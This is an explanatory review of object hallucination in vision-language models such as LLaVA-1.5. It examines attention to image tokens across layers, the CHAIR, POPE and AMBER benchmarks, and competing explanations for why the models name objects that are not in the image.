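# Weak late-layer attention to images and object hallucination in vision-language models

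## How a vision-language model uses an image, and how invented objects are counted

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text as input and writes text in reply. One of its best-known errors is object hallucination, in which the model mentions an object that is not in the picture or affirms that it is present. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that includes a microwave in its description of a kitchen without one. A popular explanation is that the late layers of the model's language component attend little to the image when the model is choosing the next word, so the text already written and the associations learned in training (kitchens tend to have microwaves) determine the word.

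A model's language prior is what it would predict from text and learned associations alone. Some invented words reappear even when researchers delete the image and keep only the preceding text, an effect called text inertia. It is harder to tell whether weak attention to the image causes the model to invent objects, because the evidence is measurements inside the model and benchmark scores, and both can be misleading.

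### From picture to words

Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and its projector converts them into a form that its language model can take in.

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the variant as ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. It takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, with one vector each. The projector, a small two-layer network, maps each patch vector to the size that the language model uses for words, and the resulting vectors are the image tokens. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the version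 with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5-7B, pairs a 24-layer encoder with a 32-layer language model called Vicuna-7B.

Vicuna had learned only from text before Liu and colleagues attached an image encoder and trained the combined model on 558,000 image-text pairs and 665,000 instruction examples. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, that such data remain far scarcer than the text used to train language models. This scarcity is one reason a strong language prior seems plausible.

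The language model receives one sequence: system instructions, the 576 image tokens, the user's question, and the text it has written so far. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image tokens come before the question, the question can't affect how they are processed, and later tokens have to get the relevant visual information by attending to them.

In each of the 32 layers, attention adds content from other tokens to every token's vector, and a feed-forward network adds the result of processing that token by itself. After layer 32, an output matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every word piece in the vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities, picks one piece, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Attention can still draw on all 576 image tokens when the model writes "microwave".

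### Attention weights and what they leave out

Attention runs in parallel copies called heads, of which LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 in every layer. Each head has its own learned matrices, and these give every token a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. For the token at position $i$, the head compares the query with the key of each position $j$ up to $i$, and then mixes the values:

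$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The expression on the left is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. The layer multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's own vector.

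Suppose a head attends to five tokens, one from the system instructions, two from the image and two from the text, with scores of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.50, 0.18, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.07. The weights of the two image tokens sum to 0.25, which is the head's visual attention ratio for the current token. If a second head has a ratio of 0.05, the average over the two heads is 0.15. Researchers, including Wang and colleagues, often average over a span of layers too.

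The ratio depends on how many tokens of each kind there are. A head that spread its weight evenly over 576 image tokens and 64 others would have a ratio of 0.90. After another 128 caption tokens, the ratio would fall to 0.75, even though the weight was still spread evenly. This matters because hallucinated objects tend to come later in a caption than real ones, a pattern that Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) control for in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*. A low ratio in a late layer also doesn't show where a word's visual content came from. An earlier layer may already have copied it into the token's vector, or the token may get it from a text token that had drawn on the image.

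High attention weights can also mislead. Because a head's weights must add up to 1, they have to go somewhere even when no token holds useful information for that head. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in language models they go largely to the first few tokens of the sequence, which every later token can attend to. These tokens, called attention sinks, receive much attention but carry little content. The paper also tested a modified softmax whose weights can add up to less than 1, which reduced the effect in a small test model but did not remove it.

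Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found sinks among the image tokens too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain image tokens, mostly from the background, receive high attention weights regardless of which word the model is processing. Their vectors have extreme values in the same two dimensions as the start-of-text token, a well-known sink in the underlying language model. Blocking attention from the text to these tokens hardly changed performance, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. Part of any visual attention ratio may therefore come from patches that contribute almost nothing.

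An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight but a short vector contributes little. A token with weight 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these products in BERT, an older text model. The separator token between passages received very large weights, but its transformed vectors were short, and larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). Even the length of the product is an imperfect measure of a token's influence, because contributions from different tokens can cancel and a long vector may not affect which noun the model chooses.

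### Reading the layers and choosing the word

The logit lens looks at content instead of weight. It takes a vector $h^{(l)}$ from an intermediate layer $l$ and passes it through the output matrix $W_U$, which normally comes only after the last layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U\, h^{(l)})$$

At the position where the next word forms, the lens shows which words score highest at layer 10 or layer 20. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use it on yes/no questions and subtract the score of "no" from the score of "yes" at every layer. Wang and colleagues apply the lens to the image tokens themselves, where a patch that shows a suitcase can decode to "suit" or "lug". A failure to decode is weaker evidence than a success, because training fits the output matrix to the last layer only, and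 an earlier vector may hold information in a form that the matrix does not decode.

Once the final probabilities exist, a decoding rule chooses the word. Say the model gives "table" 0.50, "chair" 0.30, "microwave" 0.15 and "dog" 0.05. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, here "table". Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest group of top words whose probabilities reach a set total. With a total of 0.9 the group is "table", "chair" and "microwave", and the microwave appears in about 16% of draws. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, often five, extends each of them and retains those that are most probable as a whole. A change of decoding rule can therefore change the number of invented objects while the model and its attention stay exactly as they were. (Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores that the model gives on a degraded input, alters the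 probabilities before this choice.)

### Counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, the standard metric for object hallucination in captions. It uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labeled with 80 categories of object. A program searches each caption for the names of these categories and their synonyms ("player" counts as a person). A mentioned object counts as hallucinated if it appears in neither the photograph's labels nor the captions people wrote for it. CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR_S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

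Take two invented captions. The kitchen in the first picture has neither a microwave nor a curtain, and the second caption is accurate.

| Caption | COCO objects named | Hallucinated, according to CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven, a sink, a microwave and a curtain." | 4 | 1 |
| "A dog sleeps on a couch." | 2 | 0 |

One of the six mentioned objects is hallucinated, so CHAIR_I is 16.7%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIR_S is 50%. The curtain is not counted because COCO has no such category. If the first caption had stopped after "refrigerator", both scores would be zero, even though the model would be no better at recognizing what is in the image.

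The length effect is large. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the original LLaVA two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the average caption grew by about 40%. The decoding method also affects hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues found that beam search generally lowered it, but for one older captioning model, trained directly on a caption-quality score, five beams raised CHAIR_S from 10.8% to 12.2%. Methods can therefore be compared meaningfully only under the same protocol. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows a common one, which uses 500 COCO images and up to 512 new tokens, with both greedy decoding and five beams.

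CHAIR also treats every mention of an object as a claim that the object is in the image. A caption with "a bench for people to sit on" does not assert that people are there, yet CHAIR counts about half of such mentions as hallucinations, according to Hsu and colleagues. Such mentions make up 1.3% of object mentions in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and 4.2% to 5.0% in those of four newer models, so the distortion grows as real errors become rarer.

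CHAIR also agrees poorly with human judgement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, correlated CHAIR_I with the number of hallucinations that human annotators marked, using 50 images per model. The correlation was 0.04 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and −0.32 for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of this disagreement arises because the annotators also marked wrong attributes and relations, which CHAIR was never meant to detect.

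### Asking about objects, and scoring coverage

POPE, the test that Li, Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids free text altogether. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and accepts only yes or no. Each picture comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three splits:

- random: any object that is not in the picture;
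- popular: the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset;
- adversarial: the objects that most often occur together with what is in the picture, such as a microwave for a kitchen with an oven.

COCO supplies 9,000 questions, with 500 images per split. The full test adds two more datasets, for a total of 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

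The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. One early model, MultiModal-GPT, did this on the popular and adversarial splits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 87.3 on the random split, 86.1 on the popular split and 84.2 on the adversarial split. This decline would be expected if learned co-occurrence plays a part.

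A model's POPE score can improve through a uniform shift in its answers, even if it uses the images no better. For example, a model might answer "yes" to 48 of 50 questions about present objects and 26 of 50 about absent ones, which gives it 72 right answers. Lowering the score of "yes" by the same amount on every question might then flip 4 correct and 14 wrong "yes" answers to "no". The total would rise to 82, although the change used no information about any image. A model that says "no" too often could gain in the same way from a shift towards "yes". Bendre and colleagues use such a constant shift as a control, because a method that scores no higher than the constant has not been shown to correct individual errors.

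*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of an image a description covers as well as how much it invents. It annotates 1,004 images, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) counts 337 types of object in the annotations, compared with COCO's 80. AMBER reports its own version of CHAIR and three other scores. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions, Hal is the share of descriptions with any hallucination, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as absent but likely to be invented. As *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, AMBER computes each score per image and then averages, while CHAIR on COCO pools its counts across images. The two captions above would therefore get 12.5% under AMBER's rule instead of 16.7%.

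Coverage affects how hallucination rates should be interpreted. In the original AMBER results, GPT-4V hallucinated in 30.7% of its descriptions and Qwen-VL in 23.6%. But GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the annotated objects, compared with 49.4% for Qwen-VL, and a smaller share of the objects it named were false (4.6%, compared with 5.5%). LLaVA-1.5 covered 51.0%, and 7.8% of the objects it named were false. In AMBER's yes/no part, the existence questions are only about absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on them.

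### How common the errors are now

Newer models invent objects much less often than LLaVA-1.5. Hsu and colleagues had each model caption 2,000 random COCO images and found that 28.2% of the objects asserted by LLaVA-1.5-7B were hallucinated. For four newer open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, the rate was 5.7% to 8.9%. These rates are not comparable with ordinary CHAIR_I (14.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the tests of Kang and colleagues), partly because Hsu and colleagues count an object as present only if it is in COCO's labels, while CHAIR also uses human captions.

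Bai and colleagues use "object hallucination" to cover wrong attributes (a blue car described as red) and wrong relations (a cup on a plate described as beside it), as well as objects that do not exist. CHAIR and POPE measure only the last kind, which is often the rarest of the three in newer models. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on a benchmark assembled from existing test sets. The model hallucinated on 14.0% of the questions about existence, 28.6% of those about attributes and 30.0% of those about relations. Questions about objects across several pictures are harder still. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), the best of 29 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 64.4% correctly.

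## The view that the model neglects the image and continues its own text

The popular explanation of object hallucination is that the late layers of the language model attend little to the image, and even less as the caption grows. On this view, the model then relies on its language prior and names a likely object that is absent from the image.

This view is plausible because the picture enters the model's sequence only once, near the start. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, observe that a model reasoning in text keeps restating its key terms, such as "triangle ABC", but not the picture. They call the result visual forgetting. As the view predicts, researchers have found that descriptions go wrong more often towards the end, and that a model often still produces an invented word after the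 image is removed. But weak attention to the image, reliance on the model's own text, and hallucination could all occur without the weak attention causing the hallucination.

### Attention to the image after the first layers

The standard evidence that deep layers attend little to the image comes from a paper on making vision-language models faster, *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether LLaVA-1.5-7B needs all its image tokens in all 32 layers. They ran it on 1,000 image-text pairs from captioning, question-answering and planning tasks. For each word the model generated, they recorded how much attention went to the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start), the image, the user's question and the words already generated. They divided each group's total by its number of tokens.

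In the first two layers, an average image token received half as much attention as an average system-prompt token. In the other 30 layers, it received 0.21% as much. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but the system prompt received 85% of the attention in those 30 layers, leaving at most 15% for the image, the question and the model's own words combined.

The comparison with the system prompt exaggerates the neglect, because the system prompt contains the first tokens of the sequence, where attention sinks form. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of the system prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on one captioning test fell from about 100 to 17.5, which suggests that the model relies heavily on these sinks. A ratio of 472 to 1 therefore suggests that many deep heads are idle at most steps, but it is weak evidence that the active heads ignore the image.

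Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather image content into a few "anchor" tokens, which the deep layers attend to instead of the image. Tokens in the system prompt can't hold this content, because they come before the image and cannot attend to it. Tokens in the question and the caption could serve as anchors.

Chen and colleagues deleted image tokens to find out what the deep layers would lose without them. Their method, FastV, ranks the image tokens at a chosen layer by the attention they receive and removes the lowest-ranked ones. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with deletion after layer 2. Nocaps and Flickr30k are captioning tests, scored by similarity to human-written captions. A-OKVQA and MMMU are multiple-choice tests, scored by accuracy.

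| Image tokens kept | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| 25% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| 10% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |

Deleting half of the image tokens barely lowers scores, but this is limited evidence for the view because neighboring patches of a photograph repeat much of the same information. Scores also fell only slightly when Chen and colleagues deleted half of the tokens at random. Deleting 90% of them is a better test. The Nocaps score then drops by more than a quarter, and it still drops by 11 points when the tokens are deleted only after layer 5. The later layers must therefore still be getting caption content from the image tokens. Multiple-choice scores fall much less, so the average obscures the loss in captioning, the task in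 which CHAIR counts invented objects.

None of these four tests measures hallucination. Chen and colleagues come closest with a set of yes/no questions from the MME benchmark about whether an object is in the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 185 on these questions whether it had all its image tokens or half of them.

Newer models also attend little to the image in their last layers. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) studied eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families as the models generated long reasoning answers. For each layer, they used the head with the most attention to the image, so that heads with little image attention would not lower the figure. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, this attention was strong in the intermediate layers and weak in the early and final ones. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the same pattern.

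Sammani and Deligiannis then removed every image token from a chosen layer onwards. They could remove up to 11% of the prompt's tokens, counted across all layers, with a very small loss of accuracy. This small share suggests that the models can do without the image only in the last layers. Attention to the image may be weak there only because earlier layers have already extracted the information needed to generate the next word.

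### Invented words that return without the image

If the deep layers use little information from the image, the preceding text should often be enough to produce the name of a hallucinated object. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) tested this on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They had the models describe COCO images and used CHAIR to find the hallucinated objects. For each object, they cut the description just before its name, removed the image, and let the model continue from the instruction and the remaining text. GPT-4 then checked whether the first ten new tokens mentioned the same object, counting synonyms as matches.

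The hallucinated object often reappeared. Liu, Zheng and Chen show the shares for the three models in a bar chart, without exact numbers, and describe them as a substantial proportion of all hallucinations. They call the effect text inertia and compare the model's behavior to automatic text completion.

The test shows that the text alone can produce the word, but not that low attention to the image produced it the first time. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 is describing a kitchen, has already mentioned an oven, and then mistakes a bread bin for a microwave. Either the misreading or the earlier text would be enough to produce "microwave". The model therefore still writes "microwave" when the image is removed, and the test counts the error as text inertia, even though the model used the image and misread it.

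Liu, Zheng and Chen cut their descriptions only at hallucinated objects, and a comparison with real ones would help. Without the image, the model might continue "a kitchen with a" with "refrigerator" just as reliably when the refrigerator is real. In that case text inertia would be a property of captions in general and would not explain why some of them go wrong. The remaining text also carries visual information, such as a correct "kitchen" or "oven", because the model wrote it with the image present. Changing the attention while keeping the image in place would test the causal claim more directly, and Liu, Zheng and Chen's own remedy, PAI, does this by raising the attention scores of image tokens.

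### OPERA and its summary tokens

In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism by which the text displaces the image over the course of a description. Their maps of attention between generated tokens show vertical stripes, each produced by a single token to which almost all later tokens attend. These tokens often mean little by themselves, and many are full stops or quotation marks. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that they are summary tokens, which the model uses to summarize what came before, and that later words draw on the nearby summary more than on the distant image. Since one token cannot hold all the detail of a picture, the model then continues with what is merely plausible, such as cars after a sentence that mentions a road.

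In support, they observe that hallucinations often start within the first ten tokens after a stripe. They also cut the models' descriptions of 5,000 random COCO images at the summary tokens, computed CHAIR for each piece, and found that the scores rose from one piece to the next. But a piece that follows more summary tokens also comes later in the description, when the model has usually named the large, obvious objects and what remains is harder to see. The analysis doesn't hold position constant, so it can't separate the effect of summary tokens from the effect of running out of easy objects.

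The decoding method that they built on this idea modifies beam search, with five beams. It looks at a window of recently generated tokens and takes the weight $\omega_{i,c}$ that each token $i$ gives to an earlier token $c$, using the largest value over all heads. It multiplies every weight by a scaling factor $\sigma$ of 50 and then multiplies the results down each column of the attention map. The largest column product measures how strong the stripe is:

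$$\phi = \max_{c} \prod_{i=c}^{t-1} \sigma\, \omega_{i,c}$$

The scaling makes persistent attention stand out. If four successive tokens each give the same token a weight of 0.04, every factor is 2 and the product is 16. With weights of 0.01, every factor is 0.5 and the product is about 0.06. OPERA subtracts $\phi$ from the scores of the candidate continuations, so beams that develop a strong stripe tend to rank below those without one.

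A stripe becomes visible only after several tokens have attended to the same position, and by then every beam may contain the hallucination. OPERA therefore also includes a rollback step. For each recent token, it records the position of the largest column product. If the same position appears at least 15 times, OPERA returns to that position, the presumed summary token, and chooses a different next word. After five rollbacks to the same position, it goes back one token further.

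Huang and colleagues tested four models of 7 billion parameters on 500 COCO images with up to 512 new tokens. The CHAIR_S scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 50.4 | 36.2 |

The effect on Shikra is large and persists across a range of settings. The penalty alone lowers Shikra's score from 50.4% to 41.8%, and the rollback lowers it further to 36.2%. The evidence from LLaVA-1.5 is much weaker. OPERA beats beam search by 4.2 points, or 21 captions out of 500, and greedy decoding by 0.4 points. Changing $\sigma$ from 50 to 45 or 55 raises the score from 44.6% to 47.8% or 47.5%, which removes most of the gain over beam search. When Liu, Zheng and Chen repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5, OPERA lowered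 CHAIR_S only from 46.4% to 44.6%, and CHAIR_I did not improve (14.3% to 14.4%). According to *AdaIAT* (2026), OPERA also takes more than twice as long as greedy decoding.

OPERA's gains on POPE are marginal. LLaVA-1.5's average F1 is 84.9 with beam search and 85.4 with OPERA. Huang and colleagues expected this, because a yes/no answer is too short for summary tokens to build up. They also note that OPERA makes descriptions slightly shorter, which by itself tends to lower CHAIR.

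Even where OPERA works well, it tests only part of the proposed causal chain. Its window covers only generated tokens, so the method neither measures nor directly raises attention to the image. The results with Shikra show that steering a description away from striped attention can reduce hallucination. The image may then regain influence, as Huang and colleagues propose, but the results are equally compatible with the model simply no longer elaborating on its last sentence.

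### What the image adds to the answer

If the language prior causes object hallucination, the visual information should be present in the model but fail to affect the output. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for both conditions in LLaVA-1.5, using COCO questions from POPE's random split.

Ren and colleagues first tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder alone on the questions that the full model had answered wrongly. The encoder comes from CLIP, which can also turn text into vectors, so they compared the image's vector with the vector of "A photo of a [object]" and counted a high similarity as a "yes". This method answered 83.0% of the questions correctly, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. They conclude that the encoder detects the objects and that hallucinations arise mainly from the language model's priors.

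These three figures also determine which errors LLaVA-1.5 had made, and the result undercuts the conclusion. Let $p$ be the share of the failed questions in which the object was really in the picture. With a recall of 98.3%, the encoder misses $0.017p$. With a precision of 83.7%, its false alarms amount to $0.191p$. Together these make up its 17.0% of wrong answers:

$$0.017p + 0.191p = 0.170, \qquad p \approx 0.82$$

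In about 82% of the failed cases, the object was present and LLaVA-1.5 had missed it. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have scored 82% on this set, almost the same as the encoder. In the other 18%, LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated an absent object, and the encoder was right in only about 15% of these cases. A stricter similarity threshold would reject more absent objects but also miss more present ones. At the threshold used, the test gives little reason to think that the encoder is correct where the full model hallucinates.

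For the second sign, Ren and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the image and compared the two sets of output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 1.20 on questions the model answered correctly and 0.46 on those it got wrong. The image therefore changed the output less when the answer was wrong, as expected if the model neglects the image.

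Uncertainty alone could produce the same pattern. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% without the image and a clear picture raises this to 95%, the divergence is 0.33. If a small or blurred object raises it only to 70%, the divergence is 0.02. Uncertain answers are closer to the answer without the image and are also wrong more often, whether the uncertainty comes from the encoder, the middle of the language model or a strong prior. The errors here come from the same questions as in the encoder test, so most of them are presumably wrong "no" answers, which don't fit the explanation that the prior supplies a likely object.

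Ren and colleagues' remedy is a form of contrastive decoding. It takes the scores $l_m$ that the model gives with the image and the scores $l_u$ that it gives without it, and chooses the word from

$$l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u).$$

$\alpha$ is always 1 in one version, while in the other it grows as the two distributions become more similar, because Ren and colleagues take similarity as a sign of hallucination. With the second version, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 83.3% to 87.1% on POPE's random split and from 79.0% to 83.8% on the adversarial split. These gains are over a weak baseline, which draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities. The corrected model's F1 on the random split was 86.6, while Liu, Li and colleagues had reported 87.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B without correction, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

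### Fading attention in long answers

As an answer gets longer, the added text reduces the share of attention that goes to the image, whether or not the answer is accurate. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) notes that this share tends to shrink unless the model attends more and more strongly to the image tokens.

*Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) measures the decline by splitting the denominator of the softmax into a part from text tokens, $Z_T$, and a part from image tokens, $Z_V$. The visual attention ratio then depends only on how large one is relative to the other:

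$$\frac{Z_V}{Z_V + Z_T} = \frac{1}{1 + Z_T/Z_V}$$

At first $Z_T/Z_V$ grows linearly, as expected if each new word adds about the same amount. It later levels off at nearly 100, which corresponds to a visual attention ratio of slightly more than 1%. Under pure dilution it would have kept growing, so at that stage further text no longer takes much attention away from the image.

Most of the recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer. In the models that Sammani and Deligiannis studied, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text rose. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also reports that attention to the image declines steadily over a reasoning chain. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) lengthened a model's reasoning by steering its internal states. Attention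 to the image fell further, and attention to the user's instruction increased.

Sun and colleagues went beyond attention weights and removed the image partway through the model's reasoning. They ran QVQ-72B-Preview on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about figures and charts, and excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the text alone. For the remaining questions, they let the model reason normally, kept the first part of its reasoning, deleted the image, and had it finish from there. Deleting the image early in the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while deleting it at the halfway mark lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%.

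Sun and colleagues take the small loss at the midpoint as evidence that the model relies too much on its own text by then. It could equally mean that the model no longer needs the image, just as a person who has copied down a triangle's lengths and angles can put the drawing away. Sun and colleagues also trained models to take in the image a second time midway through the reasoning, and on average these beat the previous best results on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 points. This doesn't settle the question, because the models were also trained on a large new set of reasoning examples, which could explain some or all of the gain.

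### When the model still needs the image

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model still depends on the image at different points in its answer. Starting at chosen points, they blocked attention from the answer to the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but kept everything the model had already computed. In one task, the model had to count objects of a certain color in one quarter of a synthetic scene. Its accuracy fell when they blocked the image before it had written down any of the relevant colors, but they observed no overall loss when they blocked the image after it had written them down.

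Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored image information with that of a second scene with a different correct count. This moved the answers towards the second scene's count before the colors were in the text, but not afterwards. They caution that the model may have settled on an answer by then, so writing the colors down may not be what ended its dependence on the image. Still, the amount of text mattered less than whether it already contained the facts needed to answer the question.

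An answer can depend on the image even when its visual attention ratio is zero, which matters for any measurement of attention taken as a word is generated. Osaka and colleagues blocked all attention from the answer to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the model answered without reasoning first, they observed no loss of accuracy on synthetic scenes or real photographs. The question tokens had already attended to the image, so the answer could get the visual information from them.

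Captions may be a harder case than counting. Each new object in a description of a room is a fact the text has not yet stated, so the model needs visual information again. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, tested an extreme version of this task by having five models list the coordinates of every point in dense scatter plots. Each pair of coordinates is a new claim about the image that a program can check.

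All five models became less accurate as they wrote. On charts from biomedical papers, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's points that matched a real one fell from 61.4% in the first quarter of the output to 49.1% in the last, and Qwen3.8 Flash's share fell from 50.3% to 27.9%. People had marked only some of the points in these charts, and the models wrote from left to right, so part of the decline could have come from sparser labels or harder content on the right. Goel and colleagues therefore generated charts with complete labels and mirrored them, which moved the same points from the end of the output to the beginning. On charts with a single data series, the models were 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points less accurate on the same content when they wrote it late.

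Some outputs also broke down in ways consistent with a model continuing its own text. The models copied an earlier series or filled the rest of the plot with an evenly spaced grid. A prompt could make this worse. Goel and colleagues left a rectangle empty in 60 of the synthetic charts, and GPT-5.6 Luna placed 9 points in these rectangles. When they told it that the chart contained at least a certain number of points, the model placed 651 there.

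They could inspect attention in one of the models, a version of Gemma 4 31B that they had fine-tuned on charts. Its attention to the image fell over the course of the output in all 50 real charts. Part of this fall was dilution by the growing text, but in 38 of the 50 charts, attention to the image also fell relative to attention to the rest of the prompt, which dilution does not explain. On synthetic charts, attention to the image was 5.8 percentage points lower for points in broken-down stretches than for the points just before them.

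The results so far closely match the chain. Goel and colleagues found that image attention and accuracy both declined over the length of an answer, but they found no robust difference in image attention between correct and incorrect points at a given position in the output.

They also gave the fine-tuned model the correct coordinates of 20 to 200 points and had it continue from there. The next 50 points were no less accurate after a long history than after a short one. Added text competes with the image for attention whether or not the model wrote it, so if dilution caused the errors, longer histories should have reduced accuracy. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, likewise argue that the context a model builds up, and not length itself, drives hallucination in long answers.

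## The view that the failure occurs in the middle layers

A rival explanation of object hallucination is that visual information influences the next word mainly through the network's middle layers. On this view, weak attention to the image in the last layers is normal for both real and hallucinated objects, and it is harmless if the model has already extracted the relevant information from the image. Any failure in processing visual information would occur before the last layers.

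### Object words and other words

Many figures for image attention in late layers are averages over every word in an answer, so they mix words that name objects with words such as "the", "with" and "on". Wang and colleagues separated the two groups in captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 COCO images. After the first one or two layers, object words attended to the image most strongly in layers 20–27 of 32, while other words hardly attended to it at all. The difference is large enough that Wang and colleagues use a threshold on image attention in these layers to pick out the object words in a caption.

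The measurements behind FastV average attention over all words, which can hide strong attention to the image for object words, the words that CHAIR checks. Suppose that in one layer object words give 40% of their attention to the image and other words give 5%. If one word in ten names an object, the average is only 8.5%.

This explains only part of the low attention in deep layers, because object words also attend less to the image in the last five layers. Words that do not name an object include "red" as well as "the", and *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that words for visual attributes attend strongly to the matching part of the image, as words for objects do.

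### Two maps of the same 32 layers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, divided the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B into two stages. They had the model caption 2,000 COCO images and used the annotations to sort the object words in the captions into 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated ones. For the real ones, the visual attention ratio stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26 (layers are numbered 0 to 31).

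They then applied the logit lens to each layer's attention output to measure how strongly it favors the object word the model is about to write. It favored the word weakly in layers 5–18 and more strongly in layers 19–26. They also applied the lens to the image tokens. In their example, patches decoded to unrelated words in layers 5–18 and to fitting words in layers 19–26.

Jiang and colleagues call layers 5–18 "visual information enrichment". In these layers, the position that will produce the object word gathers visual information, but the output matrix cannot yet turn that information into words. They call layers 19–26 "semantic refinement". By then the image tokens can be read as words, and attending to them raises the score of the correct object.

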